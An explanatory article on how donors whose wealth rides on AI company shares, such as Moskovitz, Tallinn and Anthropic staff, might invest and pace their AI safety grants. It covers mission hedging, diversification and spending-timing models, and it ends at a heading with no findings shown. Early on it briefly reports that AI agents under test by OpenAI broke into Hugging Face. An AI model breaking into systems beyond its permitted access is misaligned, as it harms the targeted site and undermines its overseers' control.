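# How AI safety funders whose wealth depends on AI should invest and when they should spend

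## The funders, their AI-linked wealth and the terms used

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. The companies that build the most capable models, known in the field as labs, employ their own safety researchers. Outside the labs, nonprofits do much of the work, and a small number of very rich donors supply much of the money.

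Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is one example. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is describing his own grantee, but governments have so far struggled to build the equivalent.

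Several of the donors behind such grants hold or have held large stakes in the companies that the grantees examine. An *AI-correlated funder* is a donor or foundation whose wealth rises and falls with the value of AI companies. Such a funder has to decide how to invest the money it has not yet granted and how quickly to give it away. These decisions affect each other, and the usual advice to investors and charities does not cover either very well.

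### Who pays, and out of what

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article reposted on the forum LessWrong (Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. It has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*) and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to an Associated Press report that KSL carried in November 2026, and it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. AI safety receives only part of that. Roughly half of the 2026 total is a one-off surge of money for global health charities (TNW, *The nonprofit that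 investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*).

The couple's fortune began as Facebook stock, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, is now one of the largest spenders on AI. They were also early investors in Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. In early 2025 they moved that stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not profit personally from its sale. The transfer did not by itself make the money less dependent on Anthropic's share price, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it will go to safety work.

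Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* suggests that his holding could bring him tens of billions of dollars, though it notes that outsiders don't know its size, how far later rounds diluted it, or whether he has already sold some. His giving so far has been much smaller. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*, he reports making $51 million of grants that year. He had pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million. If ether had fallen to half that price for a day, the minimum would have been $21 million, whatever was happening in AI. Part of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI work according to *SFF 2025 funding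 by cause area*.

Anthropic's founders and staff are the newest group and potentially by far the largest. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to KSL. The 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 because of a *lock-up*, a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell some or all of their stock.

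These totals change a great deal. In March 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same seven pledges at $37.8 billion. Eight months later they were worth about three times as much, although the founders had promised nothing new. None of this money is reserved for AI safety, and some of it will go to global health, animal welfare and causes that nobody has yet predicted.

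Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the best-known estimate of the charitable money in lab equity, meaning shares in companies that build frontier AI models. In May 2026 she put the combined philanthropic assets of Anthropic's founders, its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at roughly $370 billion. If the holders gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. TNW notes that under her model, annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster, while lower valuations would reduce it.

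### What happens to grants if AI shares halve

A foundation with $10 billion, all in AI shares, that gives away 10% of its assets each year would make $1 billion in grants. If AI shares halved, it would have $5 billion left and would give $500 million at the same rate. If it had instead kept half its money in AI shares and half in something that held its value, it would have $7.5 billion left and could give $750 million.

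How much harm the cut does depends on why the shares fell. If research stalls and models stop improving, dangerous systems are probably further off, and a smaller safety budget spread over more years may be enough. But shares can also fall because interest rates rise, competitors cut their prices, or investors lose patience with companies that spend more than they earn. Models might keep improving in any of these cases, and safety groups would have to lay off researchers in the middle of their work. The fortunes of several of these donors did shrink sharply in 2022.

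TNW warned that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. This is true of the second kind of fall but doubtful for the first, and much of the disagreement over how AI-correlated funders should invest is about which kind is more likely.

### Three strategies

The first strategy is to keep the AI assets, or even buy more. *Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value when the problem a donor works on gets worse, so that they have more to give then. For an AI safety funder, the problem gets worse when AI advances faster than expected, and shares in AI companies are an obvious candidate for such a hedge.

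A funder can instead diversify by selling some or all of its AI holdings and spreading the proceeds over assets whose prices do not move with them, such as bonds or shares in unrelated industries. Its grant budget would then depend much less on what investors think of AI in any given year.

A funder can instead sell its AI-linked assets and give the money away soon, while valuations are high. *Front-loading* is giving earlier than planned because the funder expects a dollar to do more good now than later. Its most extreme form is a *spend-down*, in which the funder gives away the whole fund by a planned date instead of keeping it for ever.

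Funders can combine these, and most real proposals do.

### Terms from finance

This section explains the financial terms using a made-up share, called the AI share, that has an equal chance each year of rising 60% or falling 20%.

Its *expected return* is the average of the possible returns, weighted by probability: ½ × 60% + ½ × (−20%) = 20%. Its *volatility* is how widely the returns vary, measured by their standard deviation over a year. Both outcomes are 40 percentage points from the average, so the volatility is 40%.

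A volatile share with an expected return of 20% a year typically grows more slowly than that. If it rises 60% one year and falls 20% the next, $100 becomes $160 and then $128, which is growth of about 13% a year. Large swings reduce compound growth because a percentage fall also applies to earlier gains. This matters a good deal to a foundation that intends to hold such a share for a decade.

*Diversification* reduces the swings. Suppose a second share, in an unrelated industry, has the same odds and moves independently of the first. A fund that puts half its money in each gains 60% with probability one quarter, gains 20% with probability one half, and loses 20% with probability one quarter. The expected return is still 20%, but the volatility drops to about 28% and the chance of a losing year from one half to one quarter.

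The gain depends on the *correlation* between the two shares, a number that runs from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they always move together). If ρ is the correlation, then for an even split between two shares that each have 40% volatility:

volatility of the mix = 40% × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

With ρ = 0 this gives the 28% above. With ρ = 0.8, which is closer to what one would expect for two AI companies, it gives 38%, only slightly less than for a single share. A donor who swaps half of an Anthropic stake for shares in a chipmaker has therefore diversified only a little. The *mean-variance optimal portfolio* is the mix of assets with the highest expected return for its volatility, and the models in later sections compare a funder's AI holdings with it.

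*Leverage* is investing borrowed money on top of one's own. Suppose a fund with $100 million borrows $50 million at 5% interest and puts all $150 million into the AI share. In a good year it holds $240 million, repays $52.5 million, and keeps $187.5 million, a gain of 87.5%. In a bad year it holds $120 million and keeps $67.5 million after repaying the lender, a loss of 32.5%. Expected return rises from 20% to 27.5%, and volatility from 40% to 60%. Yet after one good year followed by one bad year, the fund has about $126.6 million, slightly less than the $128 million it would have had without borrowing.

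### Terms from philanthropy

A funder cares what its money does, while ordinary investors mostly care how much they end up with. Grants have *diminishing returns* because the first grants in a field go to the strongest people and projects, and later ones go to weaker projects or to groups that already have enough money. A common simplification is that the good done grows with the logarithm of total spending, so every doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, one more dollar does half as much good in a field that spends $200 million a year as in one that spends $100 million.

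Returns can also diminish because too few people are available to choose the grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by a Coefficient staff member, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, most of which depends on a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. The post may overstate the shortage because it was written to attract applicants, but if it is even roughly right, doubling the money without adding advisers would achieve much less than twice as much.

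*Value per dollar* is the good done by one more dollar of grants at a given time and in a given state of the world. It varies with events and with how much everyone else is spending. A dollar might do three units of good if AI is advancing fast and policymakers urgently need technical advice, and one unit if progress has slowed. The first two strategies both depend on the size of this difference.

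Whether to wait also depends on how much good each dollar does. A donor who keeps $1 million in the AI share for a year will have $1.2 million on average. Leaving risk aside, waiting does more good only if a dollar next year does more than 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the good a dollar does today. If many new donors are about to start giving and the returns to giving diminish quickly, a dollar next year may well do less than that.

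The *spending rate* is the share of its capital that a funder gives away each year. Berger's example to Smith was 10%. A $100 million fund that gives 10% at the start of each year and earns 5% on the rest shrinks to about $57 million after ten years. With the same return, it could give just under 5% a year and keep its size forever, or spend everything in ten equal yearly grants of about $12.3 million.

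*AI timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating most research. They affect the spending rate because a funder may think that grants made after that point will come too late to help. If two funders have the same values and $100 million each, earning 5% a year, one who sees three years left could reasonably grant about $35 million a year, and one who sees twenty years left could reasonably grant about $7.6 million.

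A *donor-advised fund* is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and can later make grants only to eligible charities. Anthropic works with providers of such accounts, including Daffy, and matches its employees' gifts of equity with shares of its own, KSL reported. An American employee who puts in listed shares worth $1 million can claim the deduction for that year, within limits, and then take many years to recommend grants. If the account keeps the shares and they halve in value, the deduction is unchanged but the charities receive $500,000. The donor cannot take the money back or use it for a political campaign, which may matter to someone who thinks legislation is the most urgent part of AI safety.

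## 2015–2019: the argument for mission hedging

Mission hedging grew out of a debate over investing in oil, coal and tobacco companies. In the early 2010s, campaigners pressed American universities and foundations to divest, meaning to sell their shares in companies that do harm. Many endowments refused and kept a "firewall", in which investment managers seek the best return for the risk, grantmakers spend the proceeds, and neither group considers what the other is doing. Brigitte Roth Tran, then an economist at the University of California, San Diego, objected to both positions in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015). She pointed out that a harmful firm may do best when the foundation fighting it most needs money, and that neither camp made use of this.

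She developed the idea further in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017), a Federal Reserve working paper she finished in December 2016. The journal version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Roth Tran 2019).

### Roth Tran's model

A foundation starts with an endowment a₀ and a single aim, to reduce some harmful activity such as smoking. It divides the endowment among assets. A shock then changes both the level of the harmful activity, which becomes b₁, and the returns on the assets. The endowment is now a₁ = a₀(1 + r), where r is the portfolio's return. The foundation spends all of a₁ on reducing the activity from b₁ to a final level b₂. It chooses its initial assets to maximise the expected value of U(b₂), where U, its utility, is higher the less of the harmful activity remains.

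Mission hedging requires U_A, the utility that one more dollar adds after the shock (the value per dollar), to be higher when b₁ is higher. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might be, either of which is enough. First, marginal damage may increase. For example, losing the last part of a species' habitat does far more harm than losing the first part. Second, the foundation's work may have a proportional effect. An advertising campaign that persuades 2% of smokers to quit helps 200,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 400,000 in a country with 20 million, at the same cost.

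Suppose the foundation moves a little of its endowment from share k to share j. Per dollar of endowment, its expected utility changes in proportion to

E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k] + (β_j − β_k) × Cov(U_A, r_m − r_f) + Cov(U_A, ε_j − ε_k)

Here E is an expected value and Cov is a covariance, which measures how much two quantities move together. The term r_m is the return on the whole market, r_f is the return on a safe asset, β_j is how strongly share j moves with the market, and ε_j is the part of the share's return that is specific to the company.

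The first term is the difference in expected return, which any investor would consider. The second concerns the economy as a whole. A charity that retrains unemployed workers has most to do in a recession, so it should prefer shares with a low β, while one that protects open land may want a high β if developers build faster in a boom. The third term, which is central to the argument, concerns company-specific risk. When more people smoke, tobacco shares rise but the rest of the market hardly moves. Ordinary investors diversify this risk away, but an anti-smoking foundation can use it, because tobacco shares gain value when there are more smokers to help.

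If two shares have the same expected return and the same β, only the third term is left, and the foundation gains by shifting money towards the share that rises with the harm. It should continue until the sum of the terms falls to zero or it has put everything into that share. The sum normally falls because, as the tobacco holding grows, the foundation becomes richest in the states of the world where tobacco does well, and diminishing returns reduce the value of its next dollar in those states. The working paper prints the second derivative of utility with respect to assets as positive, which would mean increasing returns, but this looks like a slip because the accompanying text assumes diminishing returns. Roth Tran does not calculate how large the holding should be, a question the 2022 models took up.

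She then added three terms for the reasons endowments give for selling. Donors may give less to a foundation with objectionable holdings, the investment may itself increase the harm, and the managers may hate owning the shares. Divesting is best if any of these effects is large enough, or if the firm's prospects are poor enough, which was a common argument for selling coal shares. Investing without regard to the mission is right when none of the three effects matters and the firm's fortunes have no bearing on the foundation's work. In her view, most firewall foundations with a relevant mission own too little of the firms they oppose, and those that divest own even less.

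### What the evidence covers

Roth Tran looked for evidence on the size of these effects. Of the 81,669 American private foundations in her tax data for 2011, 64% received no donations, so they had no donors who might object. She also cites Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk's finding that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned higher returns than comparable shares. That would make the hedge cheap, though the extra return may compensate investors for extra risk.

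She did not estimate the covariance for any foundation or industry, and listed it as future work. Her paper therefore shows that mission hedging can beat the alternatives under stated conditions, but not how often real foundations meet them. In 2015 she wrote that endowments fighting climate change, lung cancer or cruelty to animals "should skew investment" towards the offending companies unless expected returns were too low. In the later text she wrote, more cautiously, that they "may benefit" from doing so. When the journal article came out, she said in the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations." The strategy mostly does not apply to universities, because their broad educational aims do not depend on oil companies, and the AEA article allows that divesting could still be right for them.

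She also noted that a foundation's own success can weaken the hedge. Funding carbon capture research does not harm oil companies, so their shares should not fall when the funder invests in them. An anti-smoking campaign does hurt tobacco companies. If investors know that good news for tobacco will bring the campaign more money, the shares will rise less on the news. An AI safety funder could be in either position, depending on what it funds. Labs can adopt a new method for testing models at little cost, but a law that delays their products would reduce the value of the shares that fund the lobbying.

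### The covariance identity

The covariance term comes from a short piece of algebra. Let W be the donor's wealth when the time comes to give, and V the value per dollar at that time. The good done is W × V, and both are uncertain beforehand. Write each as its average plus a deviation, W = W̄ + w and V = V̄ + v, where w and v average zero. Then

W × V = W̄V̄ + W̄v + V̄w + wv

Now take the average over all possible states of the world. W̄ and V̄ are fixed numbers, and v and w average zero, so the two middle terms disappear. The average of wv is by definition the covariance of W and V. Therefore

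expected good = expected wealth × expected value per dollar + Cov(wealth, value per dollar)

A donor who maximises expected wealth considers only the first term. In the earlier example, a dollar does three units of good if AI advances fast and one if progress slows. Assuming the two states are equally likely, the average value per dollar is 2. The table shows what the second term can add by comparing four ways of investing the same fund, with wealth in millions of dollars and good in millions of units.

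| Holding | Wealth if AI is fast | Wealth if AI is slow | Expected wealth | Covariance | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 220 |
| AI shares | 150 | 70 | 110 | +40 | 260 |
| Shares that fall when AI is fast | 70 | 150 | 110 | −40 | 180 |
| AI shares with a lower return | 130 | 50 | 90 | +40 | 220 |

The first three funds have the same expected wealth, and the AI shares do the most good because they pay out when grants are worth most. The last row shows that the donor could accept $20 million less in expected wealth and still do as much good as with the diversified fund. The third row matters just as much, because it shows that a donor who misjudges which way the shares will move does worse than one who never tried to hedge.

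The example assumes that the donor's own spending does not affect the value of a dollar. That is reasonable for a small donor but doubtful for one that supplies much of a field's money.

### Hillebrandt's extension to AI and other causes

*Selecting investments based on covariance with the value of charities*, a February 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was an early application of mission hedging to AI safety. It argued that AI safety donors should hold shares in American AI companies, because safety work is more valuable when rapid progress leaves less time for it, and because safety advocates already in the United States would have more influence on the leading firms if those firms were American. But its rough estimates suggested that hedging was generally worth less than one percentage point, enough only to decide between two similar investments.

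The figure is small because the assumed effect of market growth on the value of a donation is small. In a simple version that the author later explained, a market grows by 0%, 5% or 10%, and the value of a donation rises by 40% as much, so by 4% at most. With those numbers, the hedge adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Hauke Hillebrandt gave a short talk on mission hedging at a London conference in 2017. In *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, Hillebrandt (2018) imagined a climate foundation that has a $1 million endowment and gives away its annual profits. If it holds oil shares, it makes $10,000 when global warming is mild and $60,000 when it is severe. A diversified portfolio makes $50,000 in both cases. He assumed that the two outcomes are equally likely, and that $1,000 of climate grants buys 10 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) under mild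 warming and 100 under severe warming.

The oil shares earn $35,000 on average, compared with $50,000 for the diversified portfolio, but they lead to 3,050 life years rather than 2,750. With money in thousands, the identity gives 35 × 55 = 1,925 plus a covariance of 1,125 for the oil shares, and 50 × 55 = 2,750 with no covariance for the diversified portfolio.

The result depends heavily on a grant achieving ten times as much under severe warming as under mild. With Hillebrandt's returns, the oil shares come out ahead only if that ratio is above four. The 11% gain also looks large because his foundation gives away only its profits. If it gave away the whole endowment, the gain would still be 300 life years, but that would be only half a percent of the total of about 58,000.

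Hillebrandt extended the strategy beyond foundations and oil. Animal welfare donors could own meat companies. The International Monetary Fund, whose mission includes high employment, could own technology companies that may put people out of work. Someone worried about a harmful industry could take a job in it to be well placed to act if it became dangerous. Donors worried about AI could invest in the technology companies speeding up its development and give the profits to safety groups.

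He thought AI was a promising but difficult case for mission hedging. The hedge should work best if AI advances gradually, since a donor needs time to collect the gains and spend them. He also pointed out that the value of a dollar may rise with the share price for a while and then fall, because past some point it is too late for grants to help. That point is probably distant for climate change, but for an AI safety funder it could arrive within a few years of the biggest gains in AI shares, and money that comes after it is worth little.

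### Whether the hedge fits, and what it ties down

Kit Harris seems to have been the first to object in public. In a comment on the post, now available as *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, he wrote that it is often unclear whether an asset will rise or fall when grants become more effective. A donor who expects it to rise should buy more, and one who expects it to fall should hold less. If it could go either way, there is little to gain from changing the holding, and finding an asset that moves reliably in one direction may be most of the work.

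In the two-state example, the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose AI shares do well in only three out of four cases where AI advances fast, and badly in only three out of four where it is slow. The covariance falls from 40 to 20. If the shares are equally likely to do well or badly in either state, it falls to zero, and the donor has taken on the risk of AI shares for no benefit.

There are good reasons to expect AI shares to track the need for safety money only loosely. Michael Dickens, who went on to build one of the 2022 models, wrote in 2021 that more output raises a company's share price only if prices do not fall to offset it, the extra revenue becomes profit, and the profit reaches the shares. A new oil field, for example, raises output but lowers the oil price. AI companies could likewise sell much better models at much lower prices. Another commenter suggested that a scandal might push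 AI shares down while also being a sign of worse to come. Hillebrandt preferred companies that cause the harm to ones that merely tend to do well alongside it, because he expected their shares to track the harm more closely. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the identity contains only a covariance, so a supplier whose shares track AI progress more closely than the labs' own shares would be a better hedge. The separate debate about how closely AI shares track the need for safety money took place mostly after 2022.

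Hedging also ties a donor to a cause. Hillebrandt wrote that a donor willing to switch to whatever cause seems best should probably seek the highest return instead. A donor who buys oil shares to fight climate change and then decides that malaria matters more is left with a poorly diversified fund and no reason to hold it. This is less of a problem for a foundation with several causes, but such a foundation also benefits less from hedging. Roth Tran expected the company-specific term to shrink when a foundation divides its attention. Much of Good Ventures' money goes to global health, for which AI shares are not an obvious hedge, so at most they could hedge the part meant for AI safety.

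A donor's best hedge also depends on where other donors' wealth is invested. A reply to the 2017 post noted that most of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's fortune still seemed to be in Facebook shares, and that causes they supported would be short of money if Facebook collapsed. A smaller donor to those causes might therefore hedge best by betting against Facebook. The same reasoning applies when most AI safety money is in AI shares, because if every funder gets richer in the same year, the value of each dollar rises less than the danger from AI does.

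### Does buying listed shares help the company?

The most common moral objection is that by buying tobacco shares, a foundation helps to sell cigarettes. The company receives nothing when one investor buys its listed shares from another, but it can still benefit indirectly. If the extra demand raises the share price, the company can issue fewer shares to raise the same amount of money, and managers who are paid in shares may work harder to expand the harmful business.

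Roth Tran cites evidence on how much the price moves. Antti Petajisto found that shares gained up to 3% when they joined the S&P 500, which forces many funds to buy them. She also cites a model of a boycott of polluters by Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner. In their calibration, green investors have to make up at least 20% of a polluting firm's investors before it adopts cleaner technology, and she estimated that 20% of the American stock market was about $5 trillion. Studies of the boycott of firms in apartheid South Africa disagree on whether it affected share prices. *Why Divest?* (Carlson, Fisher and Lazrak, 2023) cites later research that also finds a small effect on companies' cost of capital.

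Hillebrandt argued that if ethical investors sell, the shares become slightly cheap and someone who doesn't care about the harm buys them. Hillebrandt and Halstead (2018), in *Impact investing report*, drew the same conclusion about attempts to raise share prices by buying. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* adds that if a boycott does lower share prices, the indifferent buyers earn higher returns and come to own a growing part of the economy.

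Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. In *Analyzing divestment* (2019), he argued that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective because it costs so little. An investor with a well-diversified portfolio loses almost nothing by trimming one holding slightly, so even a tiny effect on the company is worth having. Hillebrandt replied in 2020 that established companies with plenty of cash seldom need to raise capital, and that the cost grows quickly after the first dollar. He estimated that divesting from fossil fuels would cost $285 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. That figure leaves out the tenfold leverage he had granted Christiano for the sake of argument. Including it lowers the cost to about $29, which makes his objection much weaker. Jonas Vollmer, who had originally raised Christiano's post, still thought mission hedging the stronger consideration. At the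 same ten-to-one ratio, cutting the output of the largest technology companies by 1% would cost roughly $10 billion, and he was unsure that this would do any good.

Christiano's point about the first dollar applies equally to mission hedging, since an investor with a well-diversified portfolio can hold slightly more AI shares at almost no cost. The decision then depends on whether the covariance gained outweighs the help given to the company. *When to diversify?*, a late 2022 post by the Total Portfolio Project, a group that studies how altruists should invest, estimates that each dollar invested in an average listed American company makes the company about three cents bigger, with a smaller effect for the largest companies.

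If a fund moves $10 million into AI shares for a year, the company grows by $300,000 by that estimate. If the shares rise or fall 40% with the pace of AI, and the value of a safety dollar is 50% above or below its average at the same times, the covariance is worth $2 million in average grants (0.4 × 0.5 × $10 million). The purchase then backfires only if each dollar of company growth does nearly seven times as much harm as a dollar of grants does good. If the correlation is 0.3 instead of 1, the figure the same post uses for AI shares, the gain falls to $600,000 and the threshold to two times. Someone who thinks the labs are racing towards catastrophe could believe that a lab's extra dollar does that much harm.

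These estimates concern shares that already trade on a stock exchange. Hillebrandt warned that the strategy can backfire when the investor supplies money that a harmful business would otherwise lack, such as seed funding for a tobacco start-up. The investment round that Jaan Tallinn led in 2021 funded Anthropic's work directly, so the reassurance about listed shares does not apply. Selling the same shares on the stock market today would not take that money back from the company.

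Roth Tran advised foundations with the same mission to keep their combined holdings in a company small relative to its market value and normal trading volume. Anthropic's founders and employees own too much of the company to do that, and if many of them sold at once, they could lower the share price in its next funding round.

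## 2020–2022: models of how fast to spend

In Roth Tran's model, the foundation spends its whole endowment all at once, right after the shock. Real funders choose how much to give each year. In 2020, the best-developed argument about that choice favoured giving very little for a long time.

Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argued for *patient philanthropy* in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ …* (2020). Patient philanthropy means investing money for decades or even centuries, and giving it away when it can do more good than today.

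### The case for waiting

Waiting a year to spend does more good whenever r, the return on the investment, is larger than g, the rate at which the cost of doing a given amount of good rises.

Trammell expects r to be larger because most people are impatient. In his example, investments earn 6% a year while the cost of making someone better off rises 4%, because people get richer and an extra dollar helps them less. Ordinary investors could gain about 2% in welfare by waiting a year, but they value next year's welfare about 2% less than this year's, so they see no reason to save more. A donor who values both years equally gains the full 2%. Over a century the fund grows about 340-fold, and even after higher costs the donor does nearly seven times as much good as by spending at the start.

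Land prices reflect the same impatience. Trammell estimated that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can get the land from year 100 onwards for the remaining 10%. He also argued for waiting because later donors will know more about what works and because the best time in history to give is probably not now.

Other donors can strengthen the case for waiting. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, found that a patient donor who shares a cause with impatient ones often does best to give nothing until it is rich enough to shape the whole cause's spending. The advantage of waiting grows as the patient donor's share of the money shrinks. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, showed that in the simplest settings patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors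 spend nothing later.

Trammell accepted that governments might be tempted to seize or tax a very large fund meant to last for centuries. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who notes that most Western democracies outlaw patient philanthropy. For example, American private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, though donor-advised funds have no such minimum.

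AI was the main exception. Trammell told his interviewers that if AI is likely to transform society within about a decade, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it will take longer, he thought the answer was ambiguous again. His reasons for spending early included both the danger from AI and the possibility that it might make everyone so rich that saved money had no problems left to solve. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists a similar possibility, that all resources become useless, as one reason for even a donor who values future people equally to discount future money. But Trammell also thought that AI could raise investment returns and create better uses for capital.

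He added that a risk matters for timing mainly if money can reduce it. A 1% yearly chance of extinction that nobody can prevent lowers the effective return by only about one percentage point. If grants can reduce the risk and it is high now, the case for spending early is much stronger. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a more recent defence of waiting, acknowledges that there is "no simple model or empirical finding" for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Two earlier attempts did produce models, but their inputs were mostly guesses.

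### Dickens: spend most near the expected date

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens uses a model to test the intuition that funders should spend quickly if timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI) are short. AGI means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. In the model, one decision-maker controls all the money for AI safety. Every ten years for two centuries, it chooses how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest.

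AGI arrives at an unknown date. If total research spending has reached some threshold by then, which is also unknown, the AGI is friendly and the leftover money produces welfare equal to its logarithm. Otherwise everyone dies and welfare is zero. If p_t is the probability that AGI arrives in decade t, R_t the research spending up to then and K_t the capital left, the funder maximises the sum over all decades of

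p_t × P(threshold ≤ R_t) × log K_t

Spending raises the second factor and lowers the third.

Surveys at the time gave a 50% chance of AGI by around 2050. With that median, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year, once the median is within a few decades, and less after the median has passed. If the median were 100 years away, the best plan would be to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. If it were ten years away, the best plan would be to spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards.

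Spending falls after the median because Dickens's timelines have a long tail. He assumed a log-normal distribution, in which the longer AGI fails to arrive, the further off it probably is. As an illustration, he gave a 50% chance of AGI within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300. On those figures, if AGI has not arrived after 10 years, the chance that it arrives in the next 10 is about 22%. That chance falls to 16% after 30 years and 9% after 100. By then the funder has also built up a good deal of research, so another dollar is less likely to push the total past the threshold.

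The low ceiling of 5% a year comes largely from the value Dickens gave to leftover money. In an earlier draft he gave it none, and the best plan spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes everything at once. He thought this made the question trivial, since a funder who can buy only safety will obviously buy a lot of it. But the new version scores extinction as zero and survival as the logarithm of the money, so the trade-off awkwardly depends on the unit used to count the money. For a $1 billion fund counted in dollars, the logarithm is 20.7 and doubling the fund adds about 3% to welfare. Counted in millions of dollars, the logarithm is 6.9 and the same doubling adds 10%, so the funder would give up three times as much chance of survival to get it. For a donor who cares only about AI safety, the earlier draft is probably the better guide.

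A reader pointed out that the field seemed to lack people more than money, and that Open Philanthropy probably based its spending on how many good projects it could find. Dickens reran the model with labour in place of capital, treating recruitment as an investment with a 20% annual return. With AGI expected in 2050, the best plan assigned everyone to recruitment until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour to research. A high enough return therefore favours waiting again, even in a model about AI.

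### Cook and Corlouer: money, research and influence

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published a much more detailed model. A single funder again controls all the money, but it spends continuously and on two things. *Research* is the ability to make AGI safe if one had control of it, and *influence* is the degree of control over how companies and governments develop it. The funder's money M, research R and influence I change over time as follows, where x_R and x_I are its yearly spending on each:

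dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η_R × R^α_R + λ_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^η_I × I^α_I × c(t) + λ_I × I

The exponents η set how quickly returns diminish. Cook chose 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research or 15% more new influence. This gives the funder a strong reason to spread its grants over time, since spending $200 million on research in each of two years buys 62% more research than spending $400 million in one year and nothing in the other.

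The exponents α set whether an existing stock makes further gains cheaper. Cook assumed no effect for research (α_R = 0) and some for influence (α_I = 0.3), because a funder with a good reputation finds it easier to persuade people. The λ terms set how fast each stock decays. Research loses half its value in about 23 years, but influence does so in under three, since the labs that a funder has influence over may fall behind their rivals. The factor c(t) makes influence more expensive as more groups compete for it. In the model, a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and eventually it will buy 2% as much.

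The two stocks combine into *preparedness*, S, which determines Q, the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one stock can replace the other. Cook sets ρ to 0.3, which makes research and influence partial substitutes. Q is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps a lot in the steep middle and little at either end. The constants l and S₀ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies.

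The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, a log-normal curve that the user fits through two points, such as a 50% chance by 2040 and 75% by 2060. The discount rate d is 2% a year, to cover other catastrophes that would make the work useless. (The formulas above correct a missing inverse and some signs in the published ones.)

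To find the best schedule, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for choosing a path over time. It assigns each stock a *costate*, the amount by which one more unit at a given moment would raise U. On the best path, a dollar must be worth the same whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. For research this condition is

v_R × η_R × x_R^(η_R − 1) × R^α_R = v_M

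where v_R and v_M are the costates of research and money. A second condition, dv_M/dt = −r × v_M, applies Trammell's comparison to every moment. On the best schedule the value of money falls exactly as fast as money grows, so the funder gains nothing by moving a dollar from one year to another.

The funder knows how much money, research and influence it has at the start. At the end, it should have no money left, and further research or influence should be worth nothing. A numerical solver looks for a spending path that meets these starting and ending conditions. Because the success curve is S-shaped, several paths can meet them, and Cook and Corlouer warn that their method may not always find the best one.

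### What they found

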